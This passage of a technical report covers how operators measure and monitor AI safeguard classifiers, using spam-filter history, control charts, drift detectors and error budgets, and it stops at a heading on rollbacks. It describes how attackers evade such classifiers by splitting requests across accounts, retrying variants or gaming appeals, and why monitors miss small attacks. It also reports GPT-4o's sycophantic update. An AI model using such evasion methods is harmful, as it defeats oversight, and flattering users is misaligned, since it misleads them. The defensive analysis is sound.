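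Reports show that a weakness exists but not how often anyone uses it. The number of reports depends on the reward and on how many people are looking, so it could double because the reward went up. A month without reports is weak evidence of safety, because a researcher who finds a jailbreak may sell it instead of reporting it. Anthropic pays specialist firms to watch public forums and black markets for such sales, and it planned to compare the value of jailbreaks with its rewards.

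Some reports turn out to be minor or wrong. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a public claim that Anthropic rejected soon after the model's launch. Amazon researchers did get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards within days, but Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same software weaknesses. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for such reports.

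Even a real bypass that works on one question may not work on others. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question in Anthropic's public challenge, only the four mentioned earlier got past them on all eight.

The operator can learn more from a confirmed report by combining it with the other methods. It can add the reported technique to its planted prompts to check whether a fix keeps working. It can also search stored traffic for the technique and count how many people used it before the fix.

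Bounty participants can help test the delayed review, because the operator knows that they are trying to get past the safeguards. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on participants' traffic to see how many successful bypasses the classifiers detected. This measures the reviewing classifier's miss rate on attacks by skilled people, but only for the kinds of attack participants chose to try.

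### Misuse spread over many requests

Counting harmful exchanges misses some misuse, even when every exchange is labeled correctly. Suppose someone planning an attack divides the work into 60 questions and asks them over several weeks from three accounts. A student or engineer might ask any one of them. A reviewer who judges each question separately would correctly label all 60 as harmless, so the number of misses would be zero, even though the answers together helped the attacker cause harm.

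In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic similarly assumed that a non-expert trying to build weapons would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

Repeated attempts are another example. An attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of one forbidden request. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through, compared with 10% in the example service, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer, even though the classifier blocks about 297 of them on average.

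The operator therefore also needs to count accounts. It can measure the share of accounts that eventually get a harmful answer after having a request blocked. Accounts that try repeatedly are easy to find because they produce so many flags, but an attacker who divides a project into harmless-looking questions may produce none. To look for such attackers, the operator can add up each account's risk scores over several weeks, sample the highest totals more heavily, and have reviewers read the whole history. Scores that mean little separately may together form a pattern, though a biology student's account could look much the same.

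An attacker with several accounts can defeat this too, unless the operator can connect them through shared payment details or similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) tracks suspected attackers as groups, which it calls Generative Threat Groups, and describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Like bug reports, such cases show what kinds of misuse occur but not how much goes unnoticed. Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days for this work, so reviewers would not see all of a three-month project unless the earlier parts had been flagged and kept.

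## Using reports and appeals from users, as spam filters do

Email users can correct both kinds of spam filter error, by reporting spam that reached the inbox and by marking good mail in the spam folder as not spam. An AI company mainly gets reports of requests that were wrongly blocked, because users rarely complain when a safeguard lets a harmful request through.

### How spam filtering came to count both errors

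Early filters could catch most spam, but they lost too much good mail. In Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002), a rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his own collection, along with 1.2% of the good mail. Pantel and Lin presented a statistical filter in 1998 that caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. At that rate, someone who gets 50 good emails a day loses about four a week. Graham suggested in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that results like these explained why few people had taken up statistical filtering.

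Graham, a programmer, argued that for most people missing a legitimate email is "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam. His own filter used the words in a message to estimate the probability that it was spam. To reduce false positives, he made the filter count every appearance of a word in good mail twice and treat a message as spam only if the probability was above 0.9. He also proposed giving users two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that the filter would learn from each deletion. He reported that on his own mail the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had no false positives. His collection held about 4,000 good messages, so by the rule of three the true false positive rate could have been as high as 0.075%.

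In 2005, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests for search and filtering software, added a track for spam filters. Cormack and Lynam (2005), in *TREC 2005 Spam Track*, defined one error rate as the share of good messages that the filter called spam (the false positive rate) and the other as the share of spam that it let through (the miss rate). Each rate has its own denominator, so neither changes just because more spam arrives.

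People disagreed about how to weigh the two rates. According to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006), most thought that losing less good mail mattered more, though not at any price in extra spam. The organisers tried to sidestep the argument with a combined score, which averages the two rates on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{logit}(\text{score})=\frac{\text{logit}(\text{false positive rate})+\text{logit}(\text{miss rate})}{2},\qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

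The score stays the same if the odds of one error halve and the odds of the other double. In the example service, the operator could cut false positives from 4,910 to 2,455 a day and let misses rise from 10 to 18 without changing the score. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the 8 extra people the safeguard misses wanted, so an operator should report the two rates separately.

The organisers also refused to drop messages that were hard to classify, because they thought dropping them would make filters look better than they were. An operator's safeguard will likewise look better than it is if reviewers set aside the flags they can't agree on.

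### The spam folder

Most filters move suspected spam to a folder, where the user can still find it. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* describes the cost of a false positive as a combination of the chance that the filter misfiles a message, the chance that the user retrieves it, and the message's value. The simplest way to combine them is

$$\text{expected loss}=P(\text{misfiled})\times P(\text{not retrieved})\times \text{value}$$

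Graham noticed that the better a filter gets, the less often people look in the spam folder. Suppose a filter misfiles 1% of good mail and users rescue 80% of it, so they lose 0.2% of their good mail. An improved filter misfiles only 0.5%, but users now trust it and rescue only half, so they lose 0.25%, more than before. Their "not spam" reports fall from 0.8% of good mail to 0.25%, so anyone judging by reports would think the filter had improved much more than it had.

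Fallback in an AI service is similar to a spam folder, because the user still gets something. But if the service doesn't tell users about the fallback, they may not notice or report mistakes, just as people miss misfiled email when they never open their spam folder.

### Where the comparison with spam holds and where it fails

Like a spam filter, a safeguard classifier compares a score with a threshold and faces opponents who adapt. Graham compared most earlier anti-spam techniques to pesticides that only breed resistant insects. With both spam filters and safeguard classifiers, the person affected by a false positive is best placed to report it.

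If one false positive were ten times as bad as one miss, the example service should switch its classifier off, since it blocks 4,910 harmless exchanges to stop 90 harmful ones. It should stay on only if a miss is at least 55 times as bad as a false positive. That is easy to believe when the request is for help with a biological weapon, but much harder to believe when it is for a rude poem.

Kramár and colleagues at Google weighted false positives ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This looks like Graham's weighting, but they weighted rates, while Graham compared single messages. In the example service, one more miss raises the miss rate by 1 percentage point, while one more false positive raises the false positive rate by 0.00001 percentage points. Even after the tenfold weighting, a miss would count as much as 10,000 false positives.

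Someone who receives spam is its victim and sees every message the filter missed, but the victims of a safeguard classifier's miss never see the exchange.

Graham wanted each user to train a personal filter, partly so that spammers would have no single filter to practise against. An AI company can't let each user decide what counts as dangerous, so everyone faces much the same classifier. An attacker who finds a way past it can use or sell the method widely.

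Spam is also common enough to measure. Cormack and Lynam combined four collections totalling 318,482 messages, of which 113,129 were spam. The example service would take more than three years to receive that many harmful exchanges. The TREC organisers also had human verdicts to check the filters against. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes one test that gave the filter the right answer immediately after every message, which no real user does.

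### SpamAssassin's volunteers

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter that adds points to a message for each rule it matches. By default, it treats a message with 5 or more points as spam. The project sets the points for each rule using volunteers' own mail, which they sort by hand into spam and good mail.

Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs* describes how a script on the volunteer's computer downloads the latest development version each night, runs it on the sorted mail, and uploads a log. The log has one line per email, listing the rules it matched. The mail itself stays on the volunteer's computer. The project uses the logs to set the score for each rule, then sends the new scores to users.

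The method gives the project labelled results on real private mail, which would be hard to get any other way. Its weakness is that few people take part. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* puts the collection at about 1 million messages from about 15 volunteers, with occasional checks for obvious mistakes. If a rule wrongly penalises Turkish newsletters and none of the 15 reads Turkish, another million messages from the same people won't reveal the error. A proposal on the Apache SpamAssassin wiki suggested that a few dozen participants from different regions, languages and backgrounds would be enough to improve the filter.

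An AI company could ask trusted customers to do something similar. For example, a hospital could label a few thousand of its own requests, run a new classifier on them, and send back only the labels and the classifier's verdicts. The company would have to keep the classifier on its own machines, or accept that a leaked copy would let attackers test their methods without being seen. The SpamAssassin project accepts that risk by publishing its rules.

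Testing on past mail can also miss rules that will fail later, as SpamAssassin's users discovered on 1 January 2010. One rule added points to messages dated "grossly in the future". Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010) reproduces its pattern, which matched every year from 2010 to 2099. Before 2010, the rule would have matched only messages with wrong dates, so it would have looked excellent in a test on old mail. When 2010 began, it started matching nearly every new message.

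*Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (O'Shea, 2010) reports that the rule added up to 3.6 points to a message's score. That wasn't enough on its own to get a message marked as spam, so most good mail probably still arrived. The messages at risk already had a point or two for other reasons, such as heavy formatting in a newsletter. Someone who sent themselves a plain test message would have seen nothing wrong.

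LinuxSecurity's *SpamAssassin's New Year hangover* reports that the project had already received a user report of the fault in 2008 and corrected the rule in its development code, but didn't pass the correction on to users of the current version. Mike Cardwell, a developer in Britain, then raised the problem on the project's mailing list, and a corrected rule went out at about 19:00 UTC on New Year's Day.

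### Faults in Microsoft's email filters

Large providers with far more data than SpamAssassin still hear about some faults from their customers. In August 2024, administrators reported that Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, was quarantining messages that contained images, including logos in signatures. Microsoft fixed the fault within hours and redelivered over 99% of the affected mail, according to SC Magazine's *Microsoft resolves erroneous tagging of emails as malware*.

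Two more faults followed in April 2025. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that a machine-learning model marked emails with links to Adobe's websites as spam from 22 to 24 April. On 25 April, a model began to send mail from Gmail accounts to the junk folder, and users noticed the same day, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025). Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that the messages resembled those used in spam attacks. Microsoft went back to the previous model and confirmed on 1 May that this had worked.

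A fault in February 2026 took longer to repair. Microsoft had updated a rule about links to catch more sophisticated phishing, and from 00:26 UTC on 5 February the rule quarantined legitimate mail. IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) preserves the company's updates, the earliest from about 15 hours after the fault began, when Microsoft was reviewing information from its support staff. Two hours later, Microsoft had added the affected links to a list of allowed links, and the next morning it expected new mail to get through. But on 7 February, some customers reported newly quarantined messages. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Service Health Incident* (2026) dates the end of the incident to 12 February, after the company had released the last of the quarantined mail.

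These cases are good evidence that users notice sudden, widespread overblocking and failed repairs. They reveal little about how often Microsoft's own monitoring detects faults before users do, because a fault caught before anyone complained probably wouldn't make the news.

Microsoft could also deliver the trapped mail a week late. An AI company could rerun the requests it wrongly refused, but by then most people would have given up or found the answer elsewhere.

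### Published error rates under European law

Social media companies get far more appeals than AI companies. According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template and common reporting periods for these reports. The largest platforms' first reports in this format cover July to December 2025.

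TikTok removed 112 million items in the EU in that period, 93.8% of them automatically, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The company reported that 97.6% of the automated decisions later proved accurate. If that rate holds for all the automated removals, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

The 97.6% is a share of removals, so it depends heavily on how common violations are. The same measure for the example service would be 1.8%, because only 90 of its 5,000 flags are correct. But the two services' errors may be similar as shares of all traffic. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide from October to December 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, and reinstated 8.36 million. The reinstated videos were about 0.024%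 of uploads, while the example service wrongly flagged 0.049% of exchanges. The share TikTok wrongly removed is probably higher than 0.024%, since some people whose videos were wrongly removed won't have appealed.

What an accuracy figure of 97.6% means depends on how the company checks its decisions. If it reviews a random sample of removals, the figure estimates the share that were correct. If it counts every removal that nobody successfully appealed as accurate, the figure will rise whenever the appeal form becomes harder to find. Neither method counts the harmful posts that the system left up.

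Totals are even harder to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025, about a quarter of the number for the second half, but the later figure included comments for the first time. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives a total of about 104 million for the first half of 2026. The European Commission expects the common template to make platforms easier to compare. It will help with volumes, but two companies can still measure the error rates they report in different ways.

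The Act also lets users take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts cases about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparenzbericht*, 2026). An outside decision is a useful check on a company's own reviewers, who may all misread a rule in the same way. But only the most persistent users are likely to take a dispute that far.

### Collecting feedback on an AI classifier

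An AI company can collect user reports in several ways, which measure different things. A thumbs-down on a fallback answer takes one click, so many people will use it, but some will be objecting to the answer rather than the use of a fallback. The company can estimate the difference by comparing fallback answers with the same model's ordinary answers to similar questions. If users give a thumbs-down to 3% of fallback answers and 1% of ordinary ones, the fallback itself probably accounts for the two-point difference. A separate button for "this request was harmless" would be clearer still.

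A feedback command in a programming tool can attach the surrounding code and conversation, if the user agrees. That would help with cases like the blocked "Hello, world!" request in Cursor, where the request alone doesn't show why it was blocked. An appeal form takes the most effort, so fewer people use it, but those who do tell the operator what they were trying to do.

Reports and appeals overrepresent people who know how to complain. In the example service, the classifier blocks 95% of school biology questions and 0.05% of routine debugging requests, which comes to 1,900 biology questions and 1,000 debugging requests a day. If pupils appeal 1% of their blocks and programmers appeal 10%, the operator receives 19 appeals about biology and 100 about debugging, and would wrongly conclude that debugging is the bigger problem.

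Users who leave also distort the data. If half the schools give up on the service, biology appeals fall to about 10 a day and total flags fall from 5,000 to 4,050. Both changes look like improvements, but the classifier still blocks 95% of the remaining biology questions. The operator can detect this problem by comparing users whose requests scored just above the blocking threshold with users whose requests scored just below it. The two groups asked for similar things, so if fewer of the blocked users return the following month, the blocking is probably the reason.

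Attackers can appeal too. Suppose ordinary users appeal 5% of the 4,910 wrongful flags (about 245 appeals), and attackers appeal a third of the 90 flags on harmful requests (30 appeals). Harmful requests then make up 11% of appeals, about six times their share of all flags. A reviewer should therefore judge the request itself and give little weight to an unverified claim that it is for a thesis. If the operator automatically loosened the classifier wherever appeals were common, attackers could loosen it where they chose by submitting enough appeals. They could also use detailed explanations of each decision to learn where the boundary lies, though withholding explanations is hard on honest users.

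### Combining appeals with a random sample

The operator can use both sources without letting the appeals bias the total. Reviewers read every appealed flag and a random sample of the flags that nobody appealed, in one mixed queue so that they don't know which is which. The estimated number of false positives is

$$\hat F = F_A + N_U\,\hat p_U$$

where *F*ₐ is the number of appealed flags that reviewers find harmless, *N*ᵤ is the number of flags without an appeal, and *p̂*ᵤ is the harmless share in the sample of those. With the figures above, 245 of the 275 appealed flags are harmless. If 395 of 400 sampled flags from the other 4,725 are harmless too, the estimate is 245 + 4,666, or 4,911 a day. The true number is 4,910.

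The appeals hardly improve this estimate, because they cover only about a twentieth of the flags. They are more useful for finding groups that the operator never thought to track. Suppose three beekeepers appeal in the same week because the chemical weapons classifier blocked their questions about treating mites with acid vapour. A random sample of 400 flags might contain no beekeeping questions, and nobody would have set up a beekeeping segment in advance. After seeing these appeals, the operator can write a few hundred beekeeping questions, run them through the classifier, and count how many it flags.

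If the classifier blocks most of the genuine questions about bees, the operator will want to retrain it to let them through. Before releasing the new version, the operator should test it with its planted attack prompts, including some disguised as questions about bees.

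## Noticing a sudden spike or a slow drift

An operator that knows its normal flag rates from the shadow run can set alarms for changes in them instead of waiting for complaints. Sudden jumps and slow drifts need different charts. Both charts mostly reveal overblocking, because misses barely change the number of flags. Some methods for finding misses don't need human labels, but they have worked only in tests where attacks made up a large share of traffic.

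### Control charts for sudden changes

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at its normal average and limits three standard deviations above and below. A point outside the limits sets off an alarm. According to IEEE's *Control charts*, Walter Shewhart developed the method at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s.

The example service flags 5,000 exchanges a day, or about 208 an hour. If flags occur independently, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean (Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) sets out the method). The standard deviation is then the square root of 208, about 14, and the limits are

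$$\lambda \pm 3\sqrt{\lambda} = 208.3 \pm 43.3$$

The alarm goes off at 252 or more flags in an hour, or at 165 or fewer. The lower limit would catch a classifier that had stopped working altogether.

Fixed limits fail when traffic varies over the day. In a quiet hour with 200,000 exchanges, the service would normally flag about 100, which would register on the chart as a breakdown. The operator should therefore scale the limits to the traffic, setting them at 70 and 130 for that quiet hour and at 248 and 352 for a busy one with 600,000 exchanges.

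The formula also requires independent counts, according to SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts*, and retries break that condition. If every flagged user triggers five flags, the standard deviation is about 32 instead of 14, and the original limits would cause four or five false alarms a day. The operator can count flagged users instead, or calculate the limits from how much the hourly counts varied during the shadow run.

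### A chart for each segment

Suppose the classifier normally flags 10 laboratory biology questions an hour, and a fault triples that to 30. The service's total rises from 208 to about 228, which is well inside the limits, so the alarm has only about a 6% chance of going off in any one hour. A separate chart for laboratory biology would have an upper limit just below 20, so its alarm would almost certainly go off within the first hour.

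More charts mean more false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, a process that hasn't changed gives about 27 false alarms per 10,000 points, according to Maghsoodloo. That is about two a month for one hourly chart and more than three a day for 50. If each segment has only about 10 flags an hour, 50 charts give closer to four a day, because counts that small exceed the upper limit more often than 27 times in 10,000.

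Widening the limits to four standard deviations would cut this to two or three false alarms a week. The laboratory biology chart would still have about a 92% chance of catching the tripling in the first hour. Smaller rises would take longer to detect, so the operator might keep the tighter limits for segments where overblocking does the most damage, such as clinical questions.

If a segment is so small that it normally has fewer than nine flags an hour, the lower limit on its hourly chart is below zero, so the chart can't show that the classifier has stopped. Counting flags over a whole day solves this for a segment with one flag an hour, since its lower limit is then about nine flags a day.

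A control chart can also miss a serious problem that was there from the start. The example service has blocked 95% of school biology questions since launch, so the centre line on its chart is about 79 flags an hour, and that rate looks normal. Only comparing it with the intended rate would reveal the problem.

### Cumulative sums for slow drift

If flags rise by 7%, from 208 to 223 an hour, the classifier blocks about 10,000 more exchanges a month. But the rise is only one standard deviation of the hourly count, so most hours stay within the limits. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, finds such changes sooner by adding up small excesses. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives this formula:

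$$C_i=\max(0,\;C_{i-1}+y_i-k),\qquad y_i=\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *x* is the number of flags in an hour, *μ* its normal average and *σ* its standard deviation. The constant *k* is half the shift the operator wants to detect, in standard deviations. With *k* = 0.5, the alarm goes off when the sum passes 5. In normal hours, subtracting *k* brings the sum back towards zero. If every hour had 223 flags, the sum would grow by 0.5 an hour and reach 5 after ten hours. A second sum tracks falls in the same way.

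The table applies the textbook's average times to an alarm to the example service.

| Flags an hour | Rise | Control chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 | None (false alarm) | 370 hours | 465 hours |
| 216 | 3.5% | 155 hours | 38 hours |
| 223 | 7% | 44 hours | 10 hours |
| 237 | 14% | 6.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 252 | 21% | 2.0 hours | 2.6 hours |

The control chart detects large jumps slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both. The textbook advises against adding rules to make the chart more sensitive, such as an alarm after a long run of points above the centre line, because they greatly increase false alarms.

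After repairing a fault, the operator can start the sum at 2.5 instead of zero in case the repair didn't work. The chart then detects a shift of one standard deviation in about six hours instead of ten, and false alarms become only slightly more common.

The chart is less reliable for finding out when a problem began. The point where the sum last rose from zero can be too early. In the textbook's worked example, that point was the second measurement, but the average didn't change until after the seventh. An operator who dated the problem this way could blame the wrong software release.

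Control charts and cumulative-sum charts can't detect misses from flag counts, but both can track how many planted attack prompts get through. If the operator plants 300 a day and the miss rate rises from 10% to 12%, a control chart would take about three weeks to detect the change, and a cumulative-sum chart about eight days.

### How fast overblocking uses up its allowance

A chart can show a change without showing whether it is worth waking an engineer for. Reliability engineers often decide this with an error budget, the number of failures a service may have over a set period. The burn rate is how fast the service uses up this budget. At a rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period.

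Suppose the operator of the example service allows false positives on 0.06% of exchanges over 30 days, or 180,000. At its normal rate of 0.049%, the service produces about 147,000 false positives. If a fault raises the rate to 0.6%, the burn rate is 10, and the service uses up the whole 30-day allowance in three days.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (SLOs are targets for a service's reliability) suggests starting with three alarms. The table applies them to the example service.

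| Share of the 30-day allowance | Time in which it is used | False positives needed for an alarm | Normal number in that time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 3,600 | 205 | Call an engineer at once |
| 5% | 6 hours | 9,000 | 1,228 | Call an engineer at once |
| 10% | 3 days | 18,000 | 14,730 | Deal with it on a working day |

At a rate of 0.6%, the six-hour alarm would go off after about three and a half hours. The control chart would go off within the first hour, but it would also go off at 252 flags an hour, a burn rate of only about 1, which can wait until the next working day.

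Google also recommends checking a second period, one-twelfth as long as the first. The one-hour alarm then goes off only if the burn rate has also been too high over the past five minutes. Without this check, the alarm would continue for most of an hour after engineers fixed the fault.

These rules work poorly for small segments. School biology has 2,000 exchanges a day, so an allowance of 0.06% permits 36 false positives a month. A single one uses 2.8% of that allowance, which is enough to call out an engineer. Google suggests combining small services or adding artificial traffic. But a combined figure can hide the complete failure of one small segment, and successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect real users.

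An operator can't immediately tell which flags are false, so it can track all flags as a proxy for false alarms. Before loosening the threshold, it should read a sample of the flags to rule out a wave of correctly blocked attacks.

### Comparing scores without labels

A classifier gives every exchange a score, and the scores can shift long before the number of flags does. One way to detect this without human labels is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares recent scores with a reference set:

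$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

*F*(*x*) is the share of exchanges that score *x* or lower. If 95% of the reference exchanges score 0.1 or lower, but only 80% of recent ones do, then *D* is at least 0.15.

Leong tested a detector based on this statistic with four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, including reworded harmful prompts, real jailbreaks and prompts mixing English with Singlish. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed prompts, and the detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with those from the start of the run. Leong ran each combination with both window sizes and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs in total.

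The detector succeeded in 86.8% of runs. A run counted as a success if the detector raised its first alarm after the change began and raised none on a matching stream without a change. It raised an alarm in all 800 runs, so the failures came from false alarms. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

Those figures measure how well the detector detected changes in scores, not losses in accuracy. One of the five kinds of change was meant to hide harmful requests inside long harmless texts. But Leong's software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 examples the classifiers received only harmless text. The detector still raised alarms, after an average of about 25 to 47 prompts, depending on the classifier.

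The opposite failure is more dangerous. Leong also used 22 harmful prompts altered so that the DeBERTa classifier scored them as safe. The detector monitoring DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the altered prompts scored as low as harmless ones. A second classifier, as described earlier, is more likely to expose such attacks.

Ordinary variety in traffic can also set off the detector. Leong set the alarm level using harmless prompts from a single collection. On harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the level on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator should therefore set its alarm level using the shadow run rather than a public dataset.

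Even a low false alarm rate produces too many alarms on a busy service. In the main experiment, 2% to 10% of unchanged 500-prompt streams set off an alarm, depending on the classifier. The example service handles 500 exchanges about every four seconds, so a 2% rate would mean about 400 false alarms a day. The service would need a much larger window or a higher alarm level.

A larger window still wouldn't find rare attacks. If a share *ε* of traffic is new, *D* can't change by more than *ε*, however unusual the new scores are. At 10 million exchanges a day, another 100 harmful ones would change *D* by at most 0.00001. When the operator compares two full days, chance alone produces a gap of 0.0006 or more about one time in 20, so the attack would have to be about 60 times larger to stand out.

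In a simulation, Leong found that the KS detector caught changed prompts 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of traffic. A cumulative-sum detector needed only 4%, but it took about 930 prompts to detect the change. Even 4% is 4,000 times the share of harmful exchanges in the example service. Leong's evidence on the cumulative-sum detector's false alarms also conflicts. On mixed traffic, one run had false alarms in every stream, while another had almost no increase.

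Human labels can show whether accuracy has really fallen, and labels from a second model can make a small number of them more useful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a language model. In one test, a question-answering model began to receive harder questions, which it got wrong. Adding the model-made labels considerably shortened the time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models helped more. The method is better suited to detecting overblocking than misses, because an operator can easily find false positives to label.

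### When a monitor returns no score

An empty answer from a monitor can look like a real score. When reasoning models returned no answer under Leong's 16-token limit, Leong's software recorded a score of 1.0, the most dangerous. In an early screening test, 12 of 31 models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous, and Leong first suspected that their training was the cause. With a 500-token limit, three of the reasoning models gave valid scores to at least 99 of 100 prompts and perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

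People notice the overblocking when empty answers are recorded as dangerous, but recording them as safe would let harmful exchanges through with little change in the number of flags. If the example service used a reasoning model as its second stage, and the model returned empty answers for half of the 90 harmful exchanges that the service now flags, total flags would fall only from 5,000 to 4,955 a day, and none of the charts of flags would show a problem.

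The operator should therefore treat an empty answer as a failure and chart the number of empty answers separately, so that a rise from nearly zero to 45 a day would be obvious. The operator should also set the token limit using difficult harmful prompts, since these need a higher limit than harmless ones. Leong estimated that o3 needed about 164 tokens to score 90% of harmful requests with added attack text.

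### Separate alarms for misses and overblocking

A change in scores doesn't show which kind of error has increased. Sandoval and Topcu address this by splitting traffic by the classifier's verdict. Any error in the "safe" group is harmful content the classifier missed, and any error in the "unsafe" group is harmless content it blocked.

Two small probes, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts, read the classifier's internal numbers and estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong. Their training labels came from a language model applying a written policy, and once trained, the probes need no new labels. The monitor counts the verdicts that look doubtful and keeps a running sum, similar to a cumulative-sum chart, that sets off an alarm if the count stays too high. An alarm for "safe" verdicts suggests that the classifier is missing more unsafe content, and an alarm for "unsafe"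 verdicts suggests that it is blocking more safe content.

The main test used the ten simulated campaigns described earlier, each adding one new category of harm to ordinary traffic. The new material's share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. Sandoval and Topcu ran each campaign ten times, and the monitor detected all 100 runs. The first alarm always came on the "safe" side, at a median attack share of 11.5%. In two further campaigns of harmless items that the classifier wrongly blocked, the first alarm always came on the "unsafe" side, at a median share of 5.7%.

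The separate estimates are more useful for showing the direction of the error than for finding attacks sooner. A plain KS monitor also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%. The KS monitor raised no false alarms on 90 streams without attacks, while Sandoval and Topcu's monitor raised 14.

In the example service, where one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, an 11.5% share would mean 1.15 million attack exchanges a day instead of 100. If between 10% and 41% of these were harmful and missed, as in the simulation, the classifier would miss roughly 120,000 to 470,000 harmful exchanges a day, compared with 10 normally. Misses could rise a hundredfold, to 1,000 a day, and still make up only 0.01% of traffic.

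The example service would have far more data than the simulation, so a monitor tuned to the service could detect attacks that make up a smaller share of traffic. But ordinary changes, such as a new customer or the start of a school term, can easily affect more than 0.01% of traffic and would set off the same alarm. Monitoring each segment separately helps if the attack is concentrated in one, because about 260 attack exchanges a day would make up 11.5% of a segment that otherwise had 2,000. It would still miss an attacker who spreads the requests across the whole service.

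Sandoval and Topcu also tested whether retraining the probes, but not the classifier, could repair the system after an alarm. This can correct some errors because the probes can reverse verdicts they classify as wrong. Each attempt used 300 newly labelled items and another 300 to check the result, with up to four attempts per episode. The repair worked in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt, and the median number of labels used was 600. When the researchers used all the available labelled data, it worked in 87 episodes.

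That success rate depends on a lenient standard. A repair passed if, compared with before the attack, the share of harmful material caught fell by no more than five percentage points and the share of harmless material blocked rose by no more than five. The share of harmful items caught improved in only 44 of the 79 successful repairs. A five-point rise in harmless material blocked would give the example service about 500,000 more false positives a day, so it would need a far stricter limit. The service would also struggle to find enough harmful exchanges to label.

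Repeated repairs can make the monitor less sensitive. In five further tests, Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in sequence. After each successful repair, they added that campaign to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic. Two of the five sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. In one of these, attack material already made up more than half of the baseline.

An operator faces a similar risk if it keeps updating its baseline from recent traffic, as Leong recommends when harmless traffic drifts over a long period. A slow enough change becomes part of the baseline and never sets off an alarm. The operator would see the accumulated change if it also kept the original baseline from the shadow run and compared current traffic with it every month.

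## Deciding when to roll back, and to what

When an alarm goes off after a software update, engineers usually restore the previous version first and look for the cause later. With a safeguard classifier this can be dangerous, because the operator may have replaced the previous version after attackers found a way past it.

### An ordinary rollback: GPT-4o

A reversal can take days even when the previous version is safe. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

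According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company went with the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

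The ratings were a poor guide because people may prefer an answer that flatters them. The update's training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward, which OpenAI thinks helped cause the problem. Ratings would similarly mislead an operator about a classifier that is too loose, since users like getting fewer refusals.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April. The restoration took about one of the five days, and OpenAI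 spent much of the rest noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

### Why a classifier's previous version may be unsafe

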